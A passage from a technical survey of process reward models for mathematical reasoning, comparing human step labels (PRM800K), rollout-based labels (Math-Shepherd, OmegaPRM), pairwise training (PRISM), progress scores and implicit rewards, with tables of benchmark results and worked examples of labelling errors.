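| 4 × 12 = 46. | Incorrect | Negative | Incorrect |
| 46 − 30 = 16. | Incorrect | No label | Incorrect |
| Wait, 4 × 12 is 48. | Incorrect | No label | Correct |
| So 48 − 30 = 18 are left. | Incorrect | No label | Correct |

In PRM800K, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check but doesn't advance the solution, while a positive step does all four. Every other step is negative, including a correct one whose calculations are hard to verify. The instructions limited checking to about 30 seconds per step and required annotators to reject any step that needed pencil and paper. A negative label can therefore mean a mistake, a poor explanation or an unreasonable move. The treatment of neutral steps made little difference to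 selection, with 78.2% right answers when they were counted as correct and 77.4% when they were counted as incorrect.

The subtraction 46 − 30 = 16 is done correctly but uses a wrong number. An annotator who takes "given the steps before it" to mean accepting those steps would label it correct, while one who judges whether the step's conclusion is true would label it incorrect. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, consider the correctness of such steps ambiguous. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, counted any step in a set of olympiad solutions as incorrect if it was derived from an earlier mistake.

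The fourth step contradicts an earlier step, but it does so to repair an error. Yang and colleagues count a step as correct if it fixes the error or starts a new, error-free approach, and as incorrect if it builds on the error. Their rule fits soundness better than the alternatives because the final argument no longer depends on the number 46.

### Stopping at the first error

Labelling only up to the first error avoids most of these disputes. If the first error is at step $K$, the annotator gives 1 to the $K-1$ steps before it and 0 to step $K$, then stops. Each labelled step has only correct steps before it, so it is correct exactly when it follows from them.

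This convention can leave correct steps after an error unlabelled, as in one PRM800K record. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. In its third step, the model wrote 200,000 as $2^9\cdot 5^4$, which is 320,000. The annotator marked that step negative, and labelling of the solution ended there. The model then factorised 20! correctly without using the mistaken number, but none of those later steps has a label.

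For a sound solution, step labels add nothing to an answer-only label, since both imply that every step is correct. For a wrong answer, the answer-only label shows that there is an error somewhere, while the step labels also show which step contains the first one. In a ten-step solution where each step is equally likely to be the first bad one, knowing which one adds $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits of information. If a solution reaches the correct answer through a faulty step, the two kinds of label disagree, because the answer-only label marks the solution as correct and the step labels mark the error.

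The extra information from step labels matters most on hard problems. If 90% of the generator's solutions are wrong, learning that one more is wrong provides only $-\log_2 0.9$, or about 0.15 bits. Lightman and colleagues say the verifier faces a credit assignment problem, in which it has to work out which part of a bad solution made it bad.

Lightman and colleagues had annotators stop at the first error for two reasons. This made the comparison with answer-only labels simpler, because more labels would have given the PRM a larger advantage in information. It also saved work, because an annotator without an answer to check against has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

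*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows the same convention and averages the usual cross-entropy loss over the labelled steps only. This training includes no steps that follow an error, so the PRM's scores for such steps are unreliable. That does little harm when the system multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum, since one low score is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The unreliable scores matter more when the system uses only the last step's score.

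The convention also fits poorly with current reasoning models, which often make mistakes and then correct them. Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions with right answers, one with no errors and one with errors that the model later corrected. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B judged 98% of the error-free solutions correctly but only 88% of the corrected ones. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 93% to 59%, and a PRM from the Math-Shepherd project fell from 79% to 27%. The Qwen and Math-Shepherd PRMs learned from labels produced by models, so the problem isn't specific to human labels.

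Yang and colleagues then trained a PRM on labels that followed their own rules. It picked a correct answer from 64 candidates on 81.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 71.2% for a PRM trained on PRM800K. The comparison favours their PRM because it was trained on solutions from the same generator that produced the test candidates. The test also ranked candidates by the last step's score, and PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so they are poor training for scoring last steps.

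### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 to write solutions one step per line, then had annotators label the steps. At first, annotators labelled several alternative continuations at each step and could write their own if all the alternatives were bad. They spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions, so for about 95% of the dataset the researchers generated whole solutions in advance and ended each task at the first step labelled negative.

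Annotators saw the correct final answer but not a reference solution. The researchers thought a reference solution might bias annotators toward one method, whereas the answer could help them notice their own misunderstandings. The researchers collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing quality-control items and unfinished tasks left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems included 4,500 from the MATH test set, which left 500 for testing.

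The researchers chose "convincing wrong-answer" solutions for labeling, which their current best PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these (unless the answer checker was at fault), so a human label was likely to correct it. A random sample would have contained many solutions with obvious errors, which would do little to improve an already good verifier. The researchers repeated this process over ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds.

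This choice made each label more informative about wrong answers, but it also meant that annotators seldom saw a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer, so a PRM trained on PRM800K has to learn to detect bad reasoning behind right answers mostly from solutions with wrong answers. Many errors are probably similar in both kinds of solution, since a false algebraic step looks the same whether or not a later mistake cancels it. But shortcuts that tend to reach the right answer, such as assuming without proof that a symmetric case is the best one, should be rarer in the data.

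### Results on MATH and on recent exams

Lightman and colleagues compared their PRM with majority voting and with an ORM trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. They tested on 500 held-out MATH problems, with up to 1,860 candidate solutions per problem. They also tested with 100 candidates per question on recent Advanced Placement exams and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions, all released after OpenAI had assembled the model's pretraining data.

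| Test | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1,860 candidates | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the PRM's lead over both alternatives widened as the number of candidates grew. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM became slightly worse with more candidates, as the GSM8K verifier had, but the PRM did not. Weighting votes by the PRM's scores did not noticeably improve on using the scores alone.

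The ORM beat majority voting on the exams overall only because of the AMC questions, where the generator's most common answer was usually wrong. On those questions, the PRM got only about three more right than the ORM. On the 150 AP questions, the ORM did worse than majority voting, at about 72% compared with 77%, while the PRM reached 84%.

The PRM could also find rare correct solutions. In one hand-picked example, the generator solved a trigonometry problem 0.1% of the time, so about two of its 1,860 attempts would have been correct. The PRM ranked a correct one first.

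All these figures measure answer accuracy. Lightman and colleagues did not have people check whether the selected solutions with right answers also had sound reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that step labels help a verifier choose answers, but it does not measure their effect on rationale accuracy. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI cautioned that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics. The AP Chemistry and Physics tests are a modest step in that direction.

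The comparison with the ORM isn't controlled either, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions and the ORM's training set was about ten times larger. The researchers had also trained an ORM on a mix of PRM800K solutions and random samples, but it did no better.

### Separating unsound answers from the location of errors

To make a fair comparison, Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with small models, whose pretraining had used about 200 times less computing power. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM took the annotators' place. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and trained three series of verifiers on exactly the same solutions. Only the labels differed:

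- **Step labels:** the large PRM labelled each step up to the first one it considered incorrect.
- **Whole-solution labels:** a solution counted as correct only if the large PRM accepted every step.
- **Answer-only labels:** a program compared the final answer with the reference.

Here is how a perfect labeller would mark three five-step solutions:

| Solution | Step labels | Whole-solution label | Answer-only label |
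|---|---|---|---|
| All steps sound, right answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First error at step 3, right answer | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First error at step 3, wrong answer | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The whole-solution and answer-only labels have the same form and differ only for the unsound correct answer. Any difference between verifiers trained on them should therefore come from counting such solutions as good examples. The step labels and whole-solution labels reflect the same judgement of every solution, but only the step labels locate the error. If $A$ is a verifier's accuracy at selecting right answers, the total advantage of step labels splits into two parts:

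$$A_{\text{step}}-A_{\text{answer}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{step}}-A_{\text{whole}})}_{\text{locating errors}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{whole}}-A_{\text{answer}})}_{\text{removing unsound positives}}$$

When the verifiers chose among 500 candidate solutions, those trained on step labels clearly beat those trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM and those trained on final-answer checks, at every size of training set. The whole-solution labels also worked noticeably better than the final-answer checks. Counting correct answers reached by unsound reasoning as good examples therefore did harm, and knowing where the errors were still helped after those examples were removed.

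Answer-only labels did worst, even though the test measured right answers and these labels record them exactly. With unlimited training data, they should be the best labels for predicting right answers. With limited data, a solution that reached the right answer by luck probably acts like a mislabelled example, because the same faulty step will usually lead to a wrong answer on another problem.

The separation is imperfect because the large PRM made mistakes. It was biased toward accepting steps, so the researchers counted a step as incorrect whenever the PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%. Some whole-solution labels would still have been wrong, which probably made the harm from correct answers with unsound reasoning look smaller than it was. The benefit attributed to locating errors may also come partly from how the models score solutions, since a PRM's score combines its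 predictions for all the steps while an ORM's score comes from the last token.

Lightman and colleagues thought whole-solution labels were the more relevant comparison for step labels because, in their view, MATH exaggerates the problem of correct answers reached through unsound reasoning. Rates of such answers have since turned out to be high on harder problems too, so the harm they cause, which the paper set aside, matters in its own right.

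The experiment also helps explain why Uesato and colleagues, who had fewer than 10,000 step labels, found little difference in answer accuracy between a PRM and an ORM on GSM8K. In the small-scale results, a small set of step labels led to similar accuracy to a large set of answer-only labels, and step labels gave higher accuracy than answer-only labels as their number grew.

### Why most step labels are positive

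In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because a solution that first goes wrong at step eight still supplies seven positive labels and only one negative label. *Hard2Verify* shows a similar gap, even though its annotators labelled every step, including those after the first error. In that dataset, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

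Agrawal and colleagues argue that this imbalance makes PRMs accept bad steps. Bayes' rule shows how. Suppose some feature of a step is $\lambda$ times as common among correct steps as among incorrect ones. A verifier that has learned the proportions in PRM800K puts the odds that the step is correct at

$$\frac{0.731}{0.269}\,\lambda \approx 2.7\,\lambda$$

If a step's features are equally common among correct and incorrect steps, $\lambda$ is 1 and the score is 0.73, so a cutoff of 0.5 accepts the step. The verifier rejects a step only if its features are at least 2.7 times as common among incorrect steps as among correct ones. If the training data had equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, the verifier would reject any step whose features were even slightly more common among incorrect steps.

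The imbalance can explain false acceptances at a fixed cutoff, but best-of-n depends on ranking. The imbalance multiplies the odds of every step by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of individual steps, and a higher cutoff would cancel it. A bad step can outrank a good one for other reasons, such as too few training examples with subtle errors.

Lightman and colleagues describe one such error that their PRM missed. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour. But Bob can return either of his two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

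### PRISM: training on pairs of steps

In June 2026 Agrawal and colleagues proposed PRISM, a method that trains a PRM to compare steps instead of labelling each one separately. Every training example consists of a good step and a bad step that could follow the same earlier steps. If the PRM scores them $r^+$ and $r^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\,(r^+ - r^-), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

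The pair loss depends only on the gap between the good step's score and the bad step's. If the good step scores 0.85 and the bad one 0.80, the pair loss only widens that gap. Cross-entropy penalises the 0.80 heavily and pushes it toward 0, which may also lower the scores of correct steps that resemble the bad one.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs of a good and a bad step, since annotators had sometimes labelled several alternatives for the same step. The researchers raised the total to about 220,000 without new human labels by using a later step from the same solution as the bad step, such as stating the root of a quadratic equation before simplifying it. The added pairs train the PRM to reject steps that come too early, even if they are true. That may help it detect missing reasoning, but could also lead it to penalise a concise solution that skips only routine work.

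Training started with pairs that the PRM already separated well and moved on to pairs with closer scores. The researchers discarded pairs in which the bad step scored higher than the good one, which they considered too hard to learn from reliably. The discarded pairs are also the clearest cases of the fault that PRISM is meant to correct. The final training stages used about 132,000 pairs.

The main test was PRMBench, where a language model had planted errors in correct solutions. All the rows below start from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The last column is the acceptance rate for incorrect steps divided by the rate for correct ones, so lower is better.

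| Further training | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 0.72 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | 0.71 |
| Pair loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 0.66 |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% | 0.54 |

Every pair contains one good and one bad step, so the data in the second row was balanced. Cross-entropy still barely reduced false acceptances, which suggests that label imbalance was not the main cause. Comparing steps directly reduced false acceptances much more.

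PRISM also rejects three times as many correct steps as the original PRM, and these rejections add up over a long solution. If errors were independent and one rejected step ruled out a solution, the original PRM would accept about 64% of sound ten-step solutions and PRISM about 26%. A system that can draw many samples still benefits from this trade-off, but one that can draw only a few may reject every sound solution.

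Results on naturally occurring errors are weaker. *ProcessBench* consists of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error, if any. On its olympiad problems, PRISM's final version located the error in 58.5% of faulty solutions, up from 54.6%, but it recognised only 72.6% of the correct ones, down from 85.5%. The F1 score, which balances the two rates, fell from 66.7 to 64.8. F1 rose slightly on grade-school problems and hardly changed on MATH.

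Agrawal and colleagues report that answer selection improved by up to 33% in best-of-n and by up to 22% when the PRM guided the search for a solution step by step. They chose final answers by votes weighted by the PRM's scores, and their MATH-500 experiments covered only 100 problems. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with PRISM's scores as the reward. It reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% when the reward came from the original PRM, but its accuracy was slightly lower on two of the five other test sets. None of these tests checked whether solutions that reached right answers were sound.

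### What the labels cost

Step labels are expensive because someone has to read and understand each line. For *MathDebugger* (2025), 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers checked mathematical questions and marked the earliest invalidating error in wrong answers. The work took two months and cost about $50,000. Harder material takes longer. Pandit and colleagues used more than 500 hours of expert work, including three rounds of review, to label 1,860 steps in 200 olympiad solutions by 2025 models, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, 800,000 labels would take about 215,000 hours.

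Choosing which solutions to label reduces the number of labels needed. In the small-scale experiment, Lightman and colleagues compared random solutions with a selection made up mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers. They estimated that each label on the selected solutions was worth about 2.6 labels on random ones. Retraining the PRM that selected the solutions during labeling, as they had done for PRM800K, brought no further gain and made the process unstable.

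Duan and colleagues instead selected solutions by the PRM's uncertainty. Their PRM had several output layers that each scored every step, and they requested labels for a solution only if the scores were close to the cutoff or disagreed with one another. With half the labels, their PRM was as accurate as one trained on all 100,000 solutions. A language model supplied the labels, but the same method could choose solutions for people to label. It doesn't request labels for bad steps that the PRM confidently accepts, whereas selecting convincing wrong answers targets those steps.

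### Disagreement and the limits of expertise

Annotators of step labels have to agree on where a solution fails as well as whether it does. Lightman and colleagues admitted only annotators who matched the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and later removed those whose work slipped. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics for *ProcessBench* and assigned three to each solution. If the three disagreed, they added a fourth and then a fifth, until three gave the same result. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. Even among the solutions they kept, the first three had often disagreed:

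| Source of problems | First three agreed, faulty solutions | First three agreed, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The annotators agreed less often on faulty solutions, partly because they had to name the same step to count as agreeing. Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes the borderline cases, where labels would help a verifier most.

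The doctoral-level annotators hesitated over olympiad problems even though they only had to check solutions. Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, and Pandit and colleagues also supplied official solutions, but Lightman and colleagues had deliberately withheld such solutions. A reference solution makes checking faster, but it helps less when a model uses a different method, and research problems don't have one.

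When a problem is too hard for them, annotators may also approve a bad step because it looks plausible. In fewer than 1% of cases, mostly olympiad problems, the *ProcessBench* annotators found no error in a solution whose final answer was wrong. Zheng and colleagues could find and remove these solutions by checking the answers. If annotators overlook a flaw in a solution whose answer is right, checking the answer can't reveal it, and the solution enters the data as an example of sound reasoning.

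## Step labels based on the chance of finishing correctly

Human step labels cost too much for most training sets, so researchers often label steps by having a language model finish the solution. Given the problem and the first few steps, the model generates several completions, called rollouts. A program then counts how many reach the reference answer, without anyone reading the steps. The label estimates how likely a right answer is from that point, which is not the same as whether the latest step is correct.

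### Correctness and promise

The chance of a right answer after the first $t$ steps, $y_{1:t}$, is

$$Q_t = P(\text{right final answer} \mid x,\, y_{1:t})$$

This chance depends on both the steps already written and the model that writes the rest. A correct opening to a very hard problem may have a $Q$ of 0.05 because the model rarely completes the rest correctly. An incorrect step may have a $Q$ of 0.8 if the model usually corrects the mistake later, or if the mistake doesn't change the answer.

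An advantage of $Q$ is that it has a clear meaning at every point in a solution. Correctness becomes harder to define after an error, so *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it only by the position of the first bad step. The disadvantage is that a rollout can reach the right answer by sound or unsound reasoning:

$$Q_t = P(\text{right and sound}) + P(\text{right but unsound})$$

The program that checks the rollouts compares only final answers, so it counts any rollout that reaches the correct answer, even if the reasoning is flawed. Each step label therefore still depends on answer-only checking. At the last step, nothing remains to complete, so the rollout label is the same as the answer-only label.

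Some outcome reward models already estimate $Q$. The GSM8K verifier predicted the final outcome after every token, which is equivalent to labelling each partial solution with a single rollout. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that copying the outcome to every partial solution "does not assert that every preceding step is locally correct". The copied label records only whether one continuation succeeded. Sampling more rollouts makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change what it estimates. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes PRMs trained on rollout labels as a type of value model, the usual name for a model that predicts eventual success.

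### Hard and soft labels in Math-Shepherd

The best-known rollout labels come from *Math-Shepherd*. Wang and colleagues had two models each write 15 solutions to every GSM8K and MATH training problem. After removing duplicates they had about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. A 7-billion-parameter model, LLemma-7B, then wrote eight rollouts from each step. If the $N$ rollouts end in answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and the reference answer is $a^*$, the two possible labels are

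$$\ell_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j=a^*)$$

Suppose that a sound step on a hard problem leads to the right answer in 10% of rollouts. All eight rollouts fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%, and the hard label then marks the sound step as wrong. Now suppose that another step contains an error, and that 10% of its rollouts reach the right answer anyway because the model repairs the error or a later mistake cancels it. The hard label marks this step as correct 57% of the time. Changing the number of rollouts only exchanges one mistake for the other:

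| Rollouts per step | Sound step labelled wrong | Unsound step labelled correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 8 | 43% | 57% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The soft label averages 0.10 for both steps, regardless of how many rollouts the model writes. Neither label can distinguish the two steps, because they differ in soundness but have the same chance of leading to a correct final answer.

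Hard labels are less reliable on questions with few possible answers. On StrategyQA, unsound solutions reach the right answer about 54% of the time. If rollouts from a bad step succeeded at the same rate, at least one of eight would reach the right answer 99.8% of the time, so hard labels would mark nearly every step as correct.

Rollout labels work better on GSM8K, where lucky answers are rarer. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and compared their labels with hard labels based on a 70-billion-parameter model's rollouts. The two agreed 86% of the time with four rollouts per step. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which the researchers attribute to bad steps gaining a positive label, as in the last column of the table. Earlier methods that compared each step with a reference solution were 61% to 76% accurate. Soft labels moved closer to the human judgements with more rollouts,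 but verifiers trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well. Wang and colleagues used hard labels for their main PRM because they fit standard language-model training. Alibaba's Qwen team later compared both kinds of rollout label with labels from people and from a model acting as judge.

### What happens to a lucky answer

Whether rollout labels penalise an unsound correct answer depends on how it came to be right. Take the solution with two cancelling mistakes, in which a model has to add three boxes of 12 pencils and 5 loose ones. Suppose that rollouts succeed at these rates:

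| Solution so far | Rollouts that succeed | Chance that the hard label is 1 | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 90% | | |
| There are 7 loose pencils. | 20% | 83% | −70 points |
| 3 × 12 = 34. | 95% | over 99.9% | +75 points |
| 34 + 7 = 41. | 100% | 100% | +5 points |

After the first mistake, most rollouts do the remaining arithmetic correctly and get 43. After the second mistake, they only have to add 34 and 7. The success rate therefore jumps at an incorrect step.

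A PRM that had learned the soft labels exactly would give this solution 0.20 if it used the lowest step score and 1 if it used the last. Hard labels would probably mark the misreading as correct, since one success in eight is enough.

Soft labels based on rollouts can penalise a lucky answer, but they give no such warning when a shortcut reliably produces the right answer. In the earlier problem about the quadratic, a model that assumes without proof which polynomial is best will reach 17 nearly every time, so its success rate stays high from the assumption onward. On hard problems, such a shortcut may have a higher $Q$ than the start of a real derivation that the model often fails to finish.

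### Math-Shepherd's selection results

Wang and colleagues tested three generators, with 256 candidate solutions per problem. The PRM and the ORM below were trained on the same solutions, and neither uses votes.

| Generator | GSM8K: voting | GSM8K: ORM | GSM8K: PRM | MATH-500: voting | MATH-500: ORM | MATH-500: PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
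| LLemma, 34 billion | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek, 67 billion | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

Process reward models (PRMs) trained on rollout labels outperformed verifiers trained on answer-only labels by about one point on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH. They also needed fewer training solutions. With 10,000 solutions, the PRM led by about four points.

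The gains depended on a strong verifier. With a 70-billion-parameter verifier and generator, GSM8K accuracy rose as the number of candidate solutions grew, but with a 7-billion-parameter pair it fell. A small verifier that judged a large generator's solutions did worse than majority voting.

On MATH, the rollout-trained PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because PRM800K contains solutions by a GPT-4 model, which differ from those of the open generators they tested, and because their own dataset was four times larger. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a rollout label is better than a human label for the same step.

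They also used the PRM's step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the ORM supplied the reward. After this training, selecting answers with the PRM alone gave slightly lower accuracy on MATH than voting (41.1% against 42.3%), probably because the generator had become too strong for the PRM to judge well. As in the selection tests, the researchers measured only whether final answers were correct.

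### OmegaPRM's search for the first error

Labeling steps with rollouts requires no annotators but takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation with OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error, using binary search.

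The search starts with a solution that has a wrong final answer and samples rollouts from its midpoint. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the search treats the first half as correct and continues in the second half. Otherwise, it continues in the first half. It repeats this on the remaining part. For a solution of $M$ steps with $k$ rollouts at each point, this reduces the number of rollouts from about $kM$ to about $k\log_2 M$. With 16 steps and eight rollouts at each point, that is 32 rollouts instead of 128.

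The search works only if rollouts always fail after an error and at least one succeeds before it. If the midpoint is sound but has the 10% success rate from the earlier example, the search goes into the wrong half 43% of the time and does not return to the correct half. If the midpoint is unsound and its rollouts succeed equally often, the search moves past the error 57% of the time. When the only error is in the last of 16 steps, all four checks fall on sound partial solutions. If each of these has a 10% success rate, the search finds the error only about 11% of the time. Luo and colleagues reduced such mistakes by removing problems that were too hard or too easy for the generator.

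OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and searches them for errors one at a time. It starts with wrong-answer rollouts from points where most other rollouts reached the right answer, since these contain mistakes that the generator could have avoided. The idea comes from the "convincing wrong-answer" solutions that Lightman and colleagues gave their annotators. With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and the step-by-step method produced 200,000, a 75-fold difference. Binary search reduces the number of rollouts for a 16-step solution only by a factor of four, so most of the saving presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

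Steps can be arbitrary pieces of text rather than logical units. Luo and colleagues cut each solution into about 16 pieces of similar length, regardless of where the cuts fell. A person would struggle to judge whether half a sentence is correct, but a model can still continue the solution from there.

They trained their PRM on a random tenth of the labels, using the soft version. In a small test of step classification, soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy and hard labels 63.3%, a larger difference than Wang and colleagues had seen. To select answers, they took 64 samples per problem and weighted each vote by the PRM's score:

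| Source of the PRM's labels | Gemini Pro, MATH-500 | Gemini Pro, GSM8K | Gemma 2 27B, MATH-500 | Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PRM, majority voting | 67.2% | 92.7% | 54.7% | 90.6% |
| Math-Shepherd, published labels | 67.2% | 92.7% | 57.4% | 90.5% |
| Math-Shepherd's method, new labels | 67.2% | 91.8% | 55.2% | 91.4% |
| PRM800K | 67.6% | 92.9% | 57.2% | 91.7% |
| OmegaPRM | 69.4% | 93.6% | 58.2% | 92.2% |

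The paper's summary reports that Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4% on MATH-500, a gain of 18.4 points. Voting alone accounts for 16.2 of those points, and the PRM added the other 2.2, or 11 of the 500 problems.

OmegaPRM is slightly worse than Math-Shepherd at penalising correct answers reached through unsound reasoning, because its search starts from rollouts with wrong answers. The search therefore never looks for the faulty step in a solution whose answer is right. As with PRM800K, the PRM can learn about such steps only from similar ones in wrong-answer solutions.

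### Progress under a separate prover

A high $Q$ may reflect good earlier steps more than the latest one. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore score a step by how much it changes the chance of success:

$$A^{\mu}_t = Q^{\mu}_t - Q^{\mu}_{t-1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the prover, the model that writes the rollouts. It differs from the base model $\pi$, which writes the solutions. The researchers add this progress to the base model's own chance of success, with a weight $\alpha$:

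$$\text{score}_t = Q^{\pi}_t + \alpha A^{\mu}_t$$

The change matters in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best few after each step. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by $Q$ alone keeps the first step, even though it made success less likely, and may discard the second. Adding progress under a suitable prover to the score can rank the second step higher.

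The base model is a poor prover for itself. If it almost never solves the problem, its success rate is near zero before and after every step, so no step shows progress. Standard reinforcement learning on final outcomes also already uses the base model's own progress, so adding it again provides no new information.

A very strong prover also fails, because it can recover from almost any step. Setlur and colleagues show this with provers that make $K$ attempts and succeed if any is right. If the base model succeeds with probability $Q^\pi$, such a prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q^{\pi})^K$, the same as using a perfect verifier to choose among $K$ samples.

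If the base model succeeds 10% of the time from one step and 30% of the time from another, the gap between them is 20 points with one attempt. With four attempts, the success rates are 34% and 76%, a gap of 42 points. With 32 attempts, they are 97% and almost 100%, a gap of 3 points. In beam search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, four attempts worked better than two or 32. The same formula gives the chance that a hard label is 1 after $K$ rollouts, so adding rollouts to hard labels has the same effect as using a stronger prover.

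A prover can be useful even if it is weaker than the base model. A 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter model more than the larger model's own rollouts did. To be useful, a prover needs a success rate that varies between the base model's steps, and it must not rank those steps very differently from the base model.

On MATH, beam search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-n with an ORM, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. Part of the accuracy gain comes from searching step by step instead of ranking finished solutions. When Setlur and colleagues used the new score only to rank 128 finished solutions from a 9-billion-parameter model, the gain was about 4%. In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over the outcome reward alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples.

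Progress cannot penalise an unsound correct answer as a whole. Over a solution of $T$ steps, the changes add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(Q^{\mu}_t-Q^{\mu}_{t-1}\right) = Q^{\mu}_T - Q^{\mu}_0 = 1-Q^{\mu}_0$$

The total is the same for every solution to the problem that reaches the right answer. In the pencil example, the misreading loses 70 points and the false multiplication gains 75. A beam search might discard the solution after the first mistake, but if it doesn't, the second mistake receives the largest reward of any step in the solution.

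This is consistent with the aim of Setlur and colleagues, who reject step correctness as a goal because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer. They also choose the final candidate by its predicted outcome.

### Step scores from answer labels alone

Another approach needs no rollouts to label steps. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. They keep one fixed as the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train the other, $\pi_\theta$, on answer-only labels. The score of a solution is

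$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. A solution scores highly if training has made its text more probable. Training with cross-entropy raises $r$ for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits into one term for each step:

$$r(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{1:t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{1:t-1})}$$

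The model learns from whole solutions, but anyone can read off $r_t$ as a step score, called an implicit reward.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total has a meaning in terms of rollouts. If the reference model completes the first $t$ steps, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{1:t})}\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

This is because $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the full text, and averaging it over the reference model's completions gives the ratio for the first $t$ steps. The running total therefore lies between the average score of all possible completions, which resembles a soft label, and the highest score, which resembles a hard one. As $\beta$ increases, the total moves from the highest score toward the average.

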